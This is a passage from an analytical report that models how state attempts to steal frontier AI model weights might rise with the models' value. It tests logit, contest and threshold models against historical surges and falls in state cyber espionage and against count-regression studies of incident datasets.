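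λ(v) = N·e^(βv) / (e^(βv) + K)

where K is the combined weight of all the other targets and β is how strongly the choice responds to value. While the developer's share is small, K dominates the denominator, and λ(v) is close to (N/K)e^(βv). Attempts then grow exponentially with value. They level off as the developer takes up more of the N operations.

RAND's rough figure for the OC4 operations a leading state could run in a year is close to 100, so N is set at 100 here. If β is 1 and the state makes two attempts a year at v = 1, the logit gives 5.3 attempts at v = 2 and 13.1 at v = 3. The exponential in the running example gives similar figures, 5.4 and 14.8. The curves then separate, and at v = 5 the logit gives 53 attempts while the exponential gives 109, more than the state can run.

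Convexity here depends on how officials compare targets. The exponential appears because a target's appeal rises by the same amount with each unit of value. If appeal instead rises by the same amount with each doubling of value, v^β replaces e^(βv) in the formula, and attempts at first grow linearly with value for β = 1 or with its square for β = 2. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) draws the same distinction for contests, where success can depend on either the ratio of the two sides' efforts or the difference between them. No one seems to have measured which comparison intelligence agencies make, or how large β is.

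An attacker who divides a budget optimally might not produce a convex curve. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (2022) models an attacker who spreads resources over targets of different value, where each extra unit spent on a target adds less to the attack's efficiency than the one before. If y attempts on a target succeed according to the contest formula y/(y + d), with the same d for every target, the best division gives each attacked target K′√w − d attempts, where w is the target's value and K′ depends on the budget and the other targets. As long as a target is a small part of the whole, the attempts on it rise roughly with the square root of its value.

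The logit also handles similar targets badly. Skaperdas's key axiom is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which here means that a new target takes the same proportion of attempts from every existing one. If a second developer builds a model as good as the first developer's at v = 3, attempts against the first fall from 13.1 to 11.6 a year under the formula, and the second also receives 11.6. A state that needed only one of the two models would more likely split the original 13.1 attempts between them. The attack rate against a developer can therefore fall because a competitor has caught up, even if the developer's own model is still as valuable.

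### What could cause a jump

Ebel and Mitra suggest that a realistic version of their model would include large fixed costs. Before its first attempt, a state may have to recruit people who understand AI infrastructure, study the developer's suppliers and build tools for its systems. If those preparations cost as much as 20 attempts, the attacker won't begin until the expected net gain from its attempts covers them. With s at 5 per cent, the entry point rises from G/c = 19.5 to about 62, where the best number of attempts jumps from zero to 23. Above that point, the curve is the same as before.

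The jump is largest for newcomers, because a state that already has hacking teams and infrastructure has paid most of the fixed cost. The smooth curve better predicts an established state's attack rate. Fixed costs can also fall. According to *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers preferred conventional methods while adopting AI was expensive, but that fixed cost is now close to zero, and they use AI whatever the defender does. By the same reasoning, a state that had stayed out because it lacked specialists might suddenly start attacking once AI could do the specialists' work.

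Increasing returns have a similar effect. In Hirshleifer's ratio formula, the attacker's chance of success is yᵐ/(yᵐ + dᵐ), where the exponent m determines how strongly success responds to relative effort. With m = 1, this is the contest above. With m greater than 1, the first attempts add very little to the chance of success and each further one adds more, up to a point. For m = 2, the attacker makes no attempts until G/c reaches 2d, then goes straight to d attempts. If d is 10, the rate jumps from zero to 10 at G/c = 20.

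Under Hirshleifer's difference formula, an attacker with a constant cost per unit of effort either puts in at least as much effort as the defender or none at all. Hirshleifer thinks the formula suits conflicts with safe refuges and imperfect information, conditions that seem to fit espionage. The formula also gives a side that makes no effort some chance of success, which for theft could mean waiting for a leak.

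Even Ebel and Mitra's assumptions about cost and success can produce a jump if the attacker sees the result of each attempt before deciding whether to make another. In their model, it pays for all y attempts, however early one succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success, so an attacker who found the first attempt worthwhile will find the next one worthwhile too. It makes no attempts if G/c is below 1/s, and keeps trying until it succeeds if G/c is above 1/s. With s at 5 per cent, the expected number of attempts jumps from zero to 20 at G/c = 20, and further increases in value add none. This is the step-change model, although a real state would probably give up after enough failures.

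When national leaders make frontier AI a top priority, their agencies stop weighing each attempt against the other targets their operators could be attacking, which amounts to a sudden fall in the cost c. In Ebel and Mitra's formula, a fall in c to a quarter of its old value adds 27 attempts for a state that was already attacking, even if the AI model's value hasn't changed. Whether governments behave this way has to be judged from past surges in state intrusion.

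Leaders might also order an OC5 operation. If it cost $1 billion and had a 20 per cent chance of success, the prize would have to be worth at least $5 billion to justify it. Independent OC4 operations, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, could together match that 20 per cent chance for at most $220 million. An OC5 operation therefore makes sense mainly against a developer whose defences OC4 operations can't get through.

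### Testing the assumptions

These models assume risk-neutral attackers, who would pay up to $50 million for a one in two chance of $100 million. A state also risks exposure, which could bring sanctions or retaliation. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of exposure, and exposure costs the state ten times as much as an attempt, the expected cost of an attempt doubles and the entry point moves from G/c = 19.5 to 39. Risk-averse leaders would enter later still, though a government that thinks it is losing a race might take the risk earlier.

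Uncertainty about G affects an outsider's forecast of what a state will do, but not the decision of a risk-neutral state, which uses its average estimate of G. Suppose an analyst thinks that G/c is equally likely to be 10 or 40. The state would make no attempts in the first case and 14 in the second, so the expected number is 7. Putting the average ratio of 25 into the formula would give only 4.8. If the running example's step from 2 to 30 attempts is equally likely to happen anywhere between v = 2 and v = 3, the expected rate rises in a straight line between those points, so a smooth curve may be the right forecast even if the state's actual rate will jump.

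Ebel and Mitra also note that adversaries might spread false estimates of gain and loss. In their formula, a developer's exaggerated claims could raise G/c above a state's entry point.

Whether attempts succeed independently affects how many an attacker wants to make as well as how many succeed. In the earlier example, a developer's security is equally likely to be poor (s = 10 per cent) or perfect. The attacker starts at G/c = 19, almost the same point as when s is 5 per cent. At G/c = 80, though, the best number of attempts is 13.7 instead of 27.5, because a long run of failures would suggest that the defences are perfect. Each doubling of value adds only 6.6 attempts. Attacks that all rely on one newly found flaw would weaken independence in a similar way.

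The curve's shape depends most on the assumption that defence stays fixed while value rises. A developer with a more valuable model has more to lose and should spend more on protecting it. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, works out conditions under which a defender's best spending rises with the potential loss. In Ebel and Mitra's model, better security can at first provoke more attempts. With G/c at 80, lowering s from 20 to 5 per cent raises the attacker's best number of attempts from 13 to 27.5, because the attacker tries to make up for worse odds. The probability of a breach still falls, from 94 to 76 per cent. The attacker gives up only when s drops to 1.2 per cent.

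If security improves exactly in step with value, both models become linear. Suppose G doubles while a halves, which means cutting s from 5 to about 2.5 per cent. Then (G/c)a doesn't change, so the breach probability stays at 76 per cent and the number of attempts doubles from 27.5 to 55. In the contest model, doubling both d and G likewise doubles √(dG/c) − d. The linear model may therefore describe a state that faces improving defences better than one that faces fixed defences. If defences are improving, an analyst who extended the line while holding p constant would overestimate the probability of compromise.

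Defenders don't always keep pace so smoothly. Lelarge points out that investments in new security technology often come in discrete amounts, which produces discontinuities. Ebel and Mitra find that a defender's best policy can switch abruptly between paying for complete deterrence and spending nothing. In one of their examples, a breach is worth $100,000 to the attacker and costs the defender the same, and an attempt costs $10,000. The defender pays for deterrence as long as the initial chance of a breach per attempt is below about 80 per cent. Above that, deterrence is too expensive, so the defender spends nothing and the attacker goes from making no attempts to making between one and two.

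G is a financial gain in Ebel and Mitra's model, but states also have motives other than money. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) suggests that a state might steal weights to gain the status of a global superpower. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests that a state falling behind in a race to superintelligence might fear its rival's success as a threat to its existence, and might resort to military force if espionage isn't possible. Such motives fit the formulas as long as there is a limit to what leaders would give up to satisfy them. A state that believed its survival was at stake would have a G so large that cost hardly mattered, and the number of attacks it attempted would depend on how many trained operators it had. Because the supply of operators is limited, every curve must eventually level off.

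Simulated crises provide a little evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all of its games, often surprising players who had neglected security. This suggests that people asked to think like governments in a race quickly see theft as an obvious move. But the players weren't using real operators or risking real retaliation, so we can learn little from the games about how many attempts a government would make or how valuable a target would have to be before it began.

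## What past surges in state intrusion show

Four past surges in state intrusion followed a rise in the target's value: Soviet spying on the atomic bomb, the rush for COVID-19 vaccine research, Russian operations around the invasion of Ukraine, and Chinese operations against Taiwan's chip industry. In a fifth case, observed Chinese intrusions fell by about 90 per cent between 2014 and 2016, even though the secrets being stolen hadn't lost their value.

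Nobody counted attempts, in the sense used here, in any of these cases. Security companies count what they can see through their own products and customers, such as email accounts, customers or networks with an intruder inside, and prosecutors count the offences they can charge.

### Atomic secrets

Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, is probably the most famous theft of a strategic technology, but it has the fewest usable numbers. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British bomb project, began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed. The Soviet Union restarted its own uranium research in September 1942. Its known sources inside Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, came later. Fuchs arrived in August 1944, Theodore Hall volunteered to spy that autumn, and David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer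 were spying there by 1945.

On a chart, this would be a jump from zero to four sources in about a year, nearly two years after Moscow decided the subject mattered. But the timing depended on who got a job at the laboratory and was willing to talk. Fuchs and Hall both volunteered. Most failed approaches left no trace, so historians can count successes but not attempts. Even the count of successes may still change, since Seborer's role became public only in 2019.

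On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee to run an all-out bomb programme. All four sources were already in place, so the surge in spying can't have been a response to that decision.

### Vaccine research in 2020

In January 2020 coronavirus vaccine research went from a minor speciality to something every government wanted. Hackers working for Chinese intelligence seem to have reacted within days. FDAnews' *DOJ Charges Chinese Hackers for Trying to Steal COVID-19 Research* reports that American prosecutors accused two men of probing a Maryland biotechnology firm on 25 to 27 January, about a week after it announced work on a vaccine. They allegedly turned to a Californian firm on 1 February, one day after it announced its own project. SABC News reported that prosecutors described the pair as contractors for China's Ministry of State Security, and that their other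 targets included Hong Kong protesters and the office of the Dalai Lama.

Some of this activity was a search for weaknesses, which is closer to a scan than to an attempt. A second case, involving another contractor, Xu Zewei, is clearer. The US Department of Justice's April 2026 press release, *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, alleges that on about 19 February 2020 Xu told an intelligence officer in Shanghai that he had broken into a research university in Texas. Three days later, the officer allegedly directed him to the mailboxes of particular virologists and immunologists. No court has yet tested these claims.

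In January the firms had little to steal beyond a plan. The hackers were betting on what the research would be worth later.

Russia's response is harder to date. In July 2020 Britain's cyber security agency, NCSC (2020), and its American and Canadian counterparts published an advisory about APT29, a hacking group they link to Russian intelligence. They said the group had targeted vaccine developers in all three countries "throughout 2020" (BleepingComputer, 2020). The security company Kaspersky had been following the malware involved. In its *NCSC report on APT group CozyBear* (2020), a researcher says that the malware had been active only sporadically since 2018 and that the number of servers controlling it began to rise in March 2020, which would put the lag at about two months. However, Kaspersky hadn't tied the malware to any particular group, and the victims it had documented were mostly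 in the Middle East and North Africa, so the extra servers may have had nothing to do with vaccines.

North Korean groups are the last to appear in the record. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop* (November 2020) describes attacks in "recent months" by one Russian and two North Korean groups on seven companies researching vaccines and treatments. Most of the seven were vaccine makers with candidates in clinical trials. Microsoft's products blocked most of the attacks.

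The dates are January for China, perhaps March for Russia, and the second half of the year for North Korea. If they reflect when each state began rather than when someone noticed, the total rose in several steps. None of these sources gives a 2019 figure for the same companies, so the size of the rise is unknown.

A better count could not have revealed the shape of the curve either, because the value of the research jumped, and a state that responds linearly to value would also have produced a jump in attempts. The contractors also complicate the idea of a national decision. The Justice Department describes a network of Chinese companies that break into whatever they can for profit and then look for a buyer. Such companies respond to the price they expect, as the attackers in Ebel and Mitra's model do, and don't have to wait for a leader to declare a priority.

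### Ukraine

Russia's build-up to the invasion of February 2022 left much better data, but the size of the surge depends enormously on what one counts.

Google's *Fog of War* (2023) reports that from 2020 to 2022 Russian phishing rose by 250 per cent against users in Ukraine (to 3.5 times the 2020 level) and by more than 300 per cent against users in NATO countries (to more than 4 times). Microsoft (2021) reports that the number of Ukrainian customers affected by state activity rose from 6 in one year to more than 1,200 in the next, a factor of more than 200. The second year ended in June 2021, eight months before the invasion.

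The two companies cover different periods and have different customers. Microsoft's count also started from a tiny base, and a single group, which it calls Nobelium, drove the increase. One large campaign can cause such an increase. Google, for example, describes a Russian group that emailed more than 14,000 people worldwide in eleven days in the autumn of 2021. Another group wrote to at least 1,966 people in Ukraine in April 2021 and to 396 in the weeks before the invasion, a drop of four-fifths in recipients but no change in the number of campaigns. The later campaign accompanied the destruction of data at Ukrainian ministries, so it is hard to see it as the lesser effort.

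The increase in NATO countries wasn't purely Russian either. Google attributes it mainly to a Belarusian group that works closely with Russia.

Russian espionage against Ukraine rose over many months before the 2022 invasion, which looks more like the threshold or convex model than a single step. According to Microsoft's *An overview of Russia's cyberattack activity in Ukraine* (2022), groups that had targeted Ukraine only occasionally began to do so more often in March 2021, almost a year before the invasion, as troops first moved towards the border. By the middle of 2021 they were breaking into suppliers of Ukrainian and NATO organisations, and by the end of the year they had footholds in energy and IT companies that they would later attack. Microsoft adds that Ukraine had faced Russian hacking since 2014, so nobody can say exactly when ordinary spying turned into preparation for war.

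Attempts to destroy data, by contrast, rose sharply and then fell. Google's incident responders saw more destructive attacks on Ukraine in the first four months of 2022 than in the previous eight years. Microsoft counted 37 between 23 February and 8 April, treating each organisation hit as one incident. Of these, 22 came in the first eight days and 15 in the next 37 days, so the daily rate fell by 85 per cent. The step-change model doesn't allow for that fall. Google's explanation is that the attackers had gained access months earlier, used it in the first waves, and lost much of it once the victims cleaned up their systems.

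A thief who wants an AI model's weights would rather stay hidden, so the gradual rise in espionage is a better analogy than the destructive attacks. Those attacks still show that a burst of activity can be mistaken for a new permanent level.

Of the Russian activity that Microsoft told customers about, the share that ended in a successful compromise rose from 21 to 32 per cent in the year to June 2021. At face value, the success probability p rose by about half while λ was also rising, so the expected number of successful attacks grew faster than the number of attempts. Part of the rise in p may reflect a change in the mix of attacks. Microsoft notes that the compromise rate looks higher in periods with fewer mass campaigns, because those campaigns mostly fail.

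Many of the hackers had been working on other targets. Google's researchers saw a Russian group that usually targets NATO countries extend its campaigns to Ukraine. A Chinese military group moved from long-running campaigns against Russia and Mongolia to Ukrainian government bodies, and another Chinese group expanded from South-East Asia to Europe. This shift is what the logit model would predict for a state with a fixed number of operations. It also explains how states could react so fast, since they didn't have to train new hackers.

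### Taiwan's chip industry

The Taiwanese case is the closest to frontier AI, because the attacker wanted a technology and a foreign government had cut off the legal way to get it. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. The controls made chip designs more valuable to steal, without improving the designs, because they removed the option of buying the product.

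Proofpoint (2025), an email security company, identified several China-aligned groups that targeted Taiwanese semiconductor organisations between March and June 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that three previously undocumented groups targeted companies that design, make and test chips, their suppliers, and financial analysts who follow the industry. Particle News, an aggregator, gives an estimate of 15 to 20 targets. Before March 2025, Proofpoint had seen "only sporadic targeting of this sector" (quoted in PC Gamer, 2025). Proofpoint researcher Mark Kelly told Tech Wire Asia (2025) that, as far as the company knew, some of the organisations had never been targeted before.

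Proofpoint thinks export controls probably reinforced a priority that China's Five-Year Plans had already set. If so, the lag from the first controls was 29 months. That delay fits a threshold model, in which repeated tightening eventually raised the value of theft past a critical point. It would also fit a step-change model in which someone in Beijing gave an order in early 2025, or a convex model whose early rise was too gradual for one company to notice.

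Proofpoint may also have seen little activity before 2025 because of where it was looking. As it acknowledges, other companies had reported Chinese intrusions into the chip industry, some of which were more than a decade old. Without a number for the earlier "sporadic" activity, we cannot calculate the ratio of later to earlier activity, and the evidence supports little more than a rise at some point.

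### A fall that value can't explain

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, examined the agreement's effect. FireEye reviewed 262 network compromises, going back to early 2013, by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of the compromises, 182 were at American organisations.

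FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. According to MIT Technology Review, intelligence officials quietly agreed that activity had fallen, so the drop probably wasn't just a result of which customers FireEye had.

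FireEye's monthly figures count all "active" compromises, not just new ones. Lawfare reads the chart as showing 60 to 70 a month in 2014. If each of those had been new, four months would have accounted for nearly all of the 262 compromises that FireEye found in more than three years. Most must have been counted month after month while the intruder stayed inside. The number of active compromises depends on how often the groups tried, how often they got in, and how long they stayed. If each of the three fell by 60 per cent, 70 active compromises would shrink to between four and five. A fall of more than 90 per cent in the chart could therefore reflect a much smaller fall in attempts.

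It still needs an explanation, and there are several.

- **Legal pressure.** The United States indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial espionage on 19 May 2014, authorised sanctions against hackers in April 2015 and was reportedly preparing to use them that September. The indictments came just before the decline began, which fits well.
- **Exposure.** In February 2013 FireEye's Mandiant unit had publicly traced years of corporate theft to a unit of the Chinese army. Kevin Mandia, by then FireEye's chief executive, listed embarrassment over that report among the causes, NDTV reported. But intrusions stayed high for more than a year afterwards, so exposure alone can't have been enough.
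- **Reorganisation.** Xi was centralising the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. Some of the earlier hacking may have been exactly that. The effort began before the decline and continued through it, which suits a gradual fall, although the main restructuring of the army's cyber forces came only at the end of 2015.
- **The agreement itself.** Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word, as Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported. The agreement came too late to start the fall. FireEye suspects that a further dip in the summer of 2015 was staged to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.
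- **Concealment and displacement.** After a report exposed its main tool in late 2014, one group built replacements that were harder to detect. Another seems to have stopped attacking American organisations and was breaking into networks in Taiwan, India and Japan instead.

FireEye attributes the decline in intrusions to a combination of reorganisation, exposure and American pressure. It found no sign of a coordinated change across the groups. Some stopped, some moved, and one carried on attacking chemical companies with the same tools as before. This suggests many separate decisions about whether the work was still worth the trouble, rather than a single order from the top.

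None of the four curves can describe this fall. Each makes the attack rate depend only on value, so under the linear model a 90 per cent fall would mean that American trade secrets had lost 90 per cent of their value to China in two years. Rational-attacker models can describe it better because they include the cost of an attempt. In Ebel and Mitra's formula, an attacker makes 41 attempts if each has a 5 per cent chance of success and the prize is worth 160 times the cost of an attempt. For the number of attempts to fall by 60 per cent, that cost, including the risk of punishment, would have to rise to about three and a half times its original level, and for a 90 per cent fall, to more than six and a half times. The numbers are invented, but a threat of sanctions against a country that exports as much as China does could plausibly have raised the cost by roughly that much.

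A higher cost should also drive attackers away from the least valuable targets first, because those fall below the entry point. There is slight evidence of this from April and May 2016, when FireEye could see only a handful of active compromises and three groups broke into four firms connected with semiconductors. Other victims from the same period include an aerospace company and firms with data on navigation or American military projects. But they also include a healthcare organisation, a media company and a logistics firm, so the pattern is weak.

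### The cases compared

The table gives the two kinds of Russian activity in Ukraine separately, because they behaved so differently.

| Case | What changed | What was counted | Before | After | Lag | Best-fitting curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The bomb became feasible, and Los Alamos opened | Known Soviet sources at Los Alamos | 0 (mid-1944) | 4 (1945) | Nearly 2 years from the restart of Soviet research | Can't be identified; numbers followed access |
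| COVID-19 vaccines | The pandemic | Companies attacked (Microsoft) | No count | 7 companies, by 3 groups (2020) | Days for Chinese contractors, months for others | Linear or step change |
| Ukraine, espionage | Russian preparation for war | Users targeted by phishing (Google); customers affected (Microsoft) | 1 (2020, as an index); 6 customers | 3.5 (2022); over 1,200 customers | Weeks after the first troop movements, 11 months before the invasion | Threshold or convex |
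| Ukraine, destruction | The invasion | Organisations hit (Microsoft) | Fewer in eight years than in early 2022 (Google) | 22 in 8 days, then 15 in 37 days | None | A spike, which none of the four describes |
| Taiwanese chip firms | American export controls | Groups running campaigns (Proofpoint) | "Sporadic" | 3 groups in four months (2025) | 29 months from the first controls | Threshold or step change |
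| Chinese intrusions, 2014–16 | Indictments, exposure, reorganisation | Active compromises (FireEye) | Over 70 (April 2014) | Under 5 (May 2016) | Weeks after the indictments | None; value hadn't fallen |

### Value or priorities

The cases don't sort cleanly into those where the target became more valuable and those where an event changed a government's priorities. Ukrainian military emails became more valuable to Russia because Russia had decided to prepare for an invasion. Similarly, an American rule made Chinese theft in Taiwan more worthwhile, though a laboratory test of chip quality, or a benchmark for AI models, would have shown no change on the day the rule was introduced.

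The same thing could happen with AI. If a government decided to compete for the most capable models, every rival's weights would become more valuable to it. A forecaster could treat this as a jump in v or a step in the response, but either way would have to predict a political decision.

The vaccine case is the best evidence that attacks can follow the value of targets without such a decision. Contractors picked companies out of the news, and as far as the charges show, the order to read particular mailboxes in Texas came after the break-in. The 2014–16 decline is the best evidence that priorities and the downsides of attacking can outweigh value, since the attack rate fell a long way while the value of targets presumably stayed the same or rose.

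State intrusions have also risen with conflict and rivalry elsewhere. Microsoft reports that the targeting of Israeli organisations nearly quadrupled in the year to June 2021, as tensions between Israel and Iran rose, and that Iranian groups alone were responsible. Nothing suggests that the amount of information worth stealing from Israeli networks grew as much.

### What two or three points can show

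Most of the cases come down to a figure before and a figure after. That isn't enough to choose a curve, even a rough one. Take the convex model in its power form, λ = λ₀vᵏ. Two observations fix the exponent only if the change in value is known:

k = ln(λ₂/λ₁) / ln(v₂/v₁)

Google's figure for Ukraine is a 3.5-fold increase. If the value of Ukrainian targets doubled between 2020 and 2022, the exponent k is 1.8 and the response was convex. If value rose 3.5-fold, k is 1 and the response was linear. If value rose tenfold, which is plausible for a country about to be invaded, k is 0.5 and the response was concave. Microsoft's 200-fold increase, combined with a doubling of value, would give a k of 7.6. Nobody has measured v for this war, and a step or threshold between the starting and final values would also fit each of these cases exactly.

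A third observation helps distinguish the models if it falls at the right value of v. In the running example, the step-change model gives 2 attempts a year below v = 2.5 and 30 above it. The power curve 2v^2.46 gives the same values at v = 1 and v = 3, so observations at those two points can't separate the models. At v = 2, the power curve gives 11 attempts a year and the step model gives 2. Suppose an analyst sees every attempt for a year and chooses the convex curve if there are six or more. With Poisson arrivals, that rule would be wrong less than 4 per cent of the time whichever model was true. At v = 1.5, the curve gives 5.4 attempts and the step model gives 2. The best simple rule there is to choose the convex curve if there are four or more attempts, and it fails 21 per cent of the time if the curve is right and 14 per cent if the step is.

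These cases lack intermediate observations. The pandemic raised the value of vaccine research from almost nothing to very high within weeks, and no state spent a year at v = 2. AI models have been improving through a series of releases, so the middle of the curve should be observable for them. The speed of past surges may also be a poor guide, because most of these cases involved sudden events and don't show how states react to slow ones. Taiwan's chip industry is the only recent case where the pressure built up over years, and its numbers are the vaguest.

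If the attack rate levels off after a jump while value continues to rise, that favours the step-change model over a convex one. Google describes Russian phishing against Ukraine as staying elevated from February to October 2022, without reporting a further climb. This weakly suggests a plateau, although the plateau might only mean that Russia had run out of people to assign.

### The surges that didn't happen

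The list is biased because it includes only cases where something dramatic happened. The best way to correct for this is to add a case where attackers left a valuable target alone.

Power grids, pipelines and railways in NATO countries became much more valuable targets for Russia in 2022, when those countries were arming Ukraine against it. Many experts expected attacks like NotPetya, the Russian malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did billions of dollars of damage worldwide, but Google reports that it saw no surge of attacks on critical infrastructure outside Ukraine. An attack on the satellite operator Viasat hours before the invasion did disrupt remote links to 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, and a Russian military group targeted shipping and rail companies in several European countries. Intruders may also have entered other networks and stayed there undetected.

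In the same countries and the same year, phishing against users more than quadrupled. Much of that increase came from the Belarusian group, which specialises in espionage, so the figures don't show the same hackers choosing espionage over destruction. But Russia had groups that could destroy data, and it used them almost entirely inside Ukraine. The most likely reason is that blacking out a NATO member could have brought retaliation, whereas reading its emails wouldn't have. As the rational-attacker models would predict, a rise in the value of targets led to more attacks only where the risk of retaliation stayed low. Stealing model weights is espionage, so it belongs with the kind of attack that surged, unless governments come to regard the theft of a frontier model as closer to an act of war.

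Taiwan's chip firms between late 2022 and early 2025 may be a second example, based on Proofpoint's evidence. For over two years after the first export controls, Proofpoint saw nothing it considered an increase in state attacks on them. If it had published a report in 2024, the industry would have looked like a case of rising value with no surge.

Security companies seldom report that activity was normal, and some of the surges they do report will be due to chance. Suppose that Proofpoint sees, on average, one Chinese group start a campaign against a given industry every four months. It would then see three or more in about 8 per cent of four-month periods, even if the underlying rate never changed. A company that watched twenty such industries could expect to see and report one or two of these apparent surges in any four months.

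Counting only the surges can greatly inflate an estimate of how steeply attacks rise with a target's value. Suppose ten targets double in value, and attacks rise tenfold on two of them but don't change on the other eight. The average rise is 2.8 times, which corresponds to a power curve with exponent k = 1.5. An analyst who had heard only of the two surges would calculate k = 3.3. If value then rose another fourfold, k = 1.5 would imply about eight times as many attacks, and k = 3.3 about a hundred times as many.

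## What incident data can and cannot distinguish

A record that covers both quiet and busy years would avoid the bias towards surges. Three public datasets were meant to provide this for state cyber operations, and political scientists have used them to study who attacks whom and how often. But these datasets mostly leave out failed attempts, and most of the studies compare countries instead of following one target as its value rises.

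### What the datasets count

The largest dataset is the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), which holds more than 4,000 incidents according to SWP, a German research institute that helps to run it. EuRepoC includes an incident if it breached the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, was publicly reported and had a political dimension, such as a state victim or a link to a state attacker. Attacks by criminals and politically motivated amateurs can qualify too. Under the project's codebook (EuRepoC, 2023), foiled operations count only if they meet certain conditions. Members of the team explained in Lawfare that they couldn't log the millions of attacks that flood websites with traffic each year, so they chose operations that led to indictments or sanctions, entered the policy debate or hit political targets.

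The *Cyber Operations Tracker* from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is narrower. It lists publicly known operations since 2005 that a state or state affiliate is suspected of carrying out.

The third, the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID), records operations between pairs of rival states. *How Does the Size of the State's Winning Coalition Affect Its Behaviour* (Klovak, 2026), a master's thesis from the Kyiv School of Economics, describes its contents. One entry may be a single day's incident or a campaign of thousands of events over several years. Because DCID focuses on rival pairs, it misses many operations with several attackers or victims. For instance, it omits Regin, a suspected British and American operation against fourteen countries that the Council's tracker lists.

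| Dataset | One entry is | What gets in | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuRepoC | An incident | Publicly reported breaches with a political dimension, by states or others | Since 2000; over 4,000 incidents |
| Council on Foreign Relations tracker | An incident | Publicly known operations by suspected state actors | Since 2005 |
| DCID 2.0 | An operation by one state against a rival | Known state operations | 2000–2020; 429 operations, 31 countries |

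The direction of a trend can depend on whether operations or targets are counted. Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger report in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* that EuRepoC's count of operations against targets in the European Union fell by 15 per cent, from 211 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, while the number of targets affected rose by 9 per cent, from 357 to 388. The counts diverged because single operations increasingly hit several organisations at once.

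A dataset of breaches also mixes the attack rate with the success probability, p. EuRepoC's count is roughly the number of attempts times p times the detection rate. If defences improve while states attack more often, the count could stay flat for years.

### Models for counts

Klovak's thesis uses two of the standard models for analysing such counts and tests a third. Klovak studies whether leaders who depend on a small group of supporters order more cyber operations than leaders who depend on a large one. Each observation is one country's operations against another in one year. The data cover 174 countries from 2007 to 2020 and contain 412,118 observations, of which only 205 include any operation.

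The simplest tool is Poisson regression, which treats each year's count as a Poisson variable and sets the logarithm of its expected value equal to a weighted sum of explanatory variables:

ln λ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The logarithm, known as the log link, keeps the predicted rate above zero. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, but the variance in Klovak's data far exceeds the mean. The 205 observations contain 398 operations, nearly two each. If operations had occurred at random, at an average of one per thousand observations, almost no observation would have contained more than one.

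Negative binomial regression allows for this bunching. It keeps the equation for λ but sets the variance at λ + αλ², where α measures how strongly the counts bunch. When α = 0, the model is the same as the Poisson model. Bunching arises if some pairs of countries are more hostile than the variables can explain, or if one operation leads to another.

A zero-inflated model adds a second equation. Most pairs of countries never hack each other, so the model first estimates the probability π that a pair is active at all, using a logistic curve, and then estimates how many operations an active pair produces:

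expected count = π(x) · μ(x), where π(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₀ + a₁x))

If a₁ is large, π rises from almost 0 to almost 1 over a narrow range of x. The expected count stays near zero up to that range and then rises sharply, much as in the threshold model. If μ is constant, the rise looks like a step change. The threshold model starts from a background rate λ₀, but here the flat part of the curve is at zero. A developer that already receives two attempts a year is therefore past this kind of gate.

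A model with the gate fits Klovak's data much better. For 145 unprovoked operations between 2007 and 2014, adding the gate lowers the AIC, a score that falls with better fit and rises with extra parameters, from 1,345 to 1,181. It also reverses the estimated relationship between a country's military, energy and population strength and the number of operations it suffers. The coefficient changes from +20.1 to −12.3, so the same data can produce a rising or a falling curve, depending on whether the model includes the gate.

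The better fit means that country pairs divide into active and inactive ones. This would be true even if every active state responded linearly to target value, so the fit isn't evidence that states have a value threshold. Klovak also acknowledges that the model can't separate states that chose not to attack from states whose attacks nobody detected.

### The exponential hidden in the log link

A regression with a log link sets log λ = b₀ + b₁x, so λ = e^(b₀ + b₁x). If x is the value of a target, this is the exponential form of the convex model. The regression therefore assumes an exponential response and estimates how steep it is, so a significant positive coefficient is not evidence that the response is exponential.

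Suppose the true rates are linear, at 2, 4 and 6 attempts a year for v = 1, 2 and 3. A Poisson regression on v fits rates of 2.2, 3.7 and 6.2, so the analyst would report that attempts grow by 69 per cent with each unit of value and would see nothing wrong with the fit. But at v = 6 the fitted curve predicts about 30 attempts a year, while the true rate is 12.

Using ln v in the equation instead of v gives the power form, λ = e^(b₀)·v^(b₁), where b₁ is the exponent k, so this version can test a linear response (k = 1) against a convex one (k > 1). Klovak uses the logarithm of the victim's GDP per head. The exponent is 0.55 in the main model, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.3 to 0.8, and stays below 0.6 in all seven models. Doubling a country's GDP per head is associated with 46 per cent more operations against it, which is a concave response. This would be evidence against both the linear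 and the convex model if GDP per head were a good measure of what attackers want, but a foreign intelligence agency may need little from a rich country and still target a poor one that has a nuclear programme.

### What the studies found

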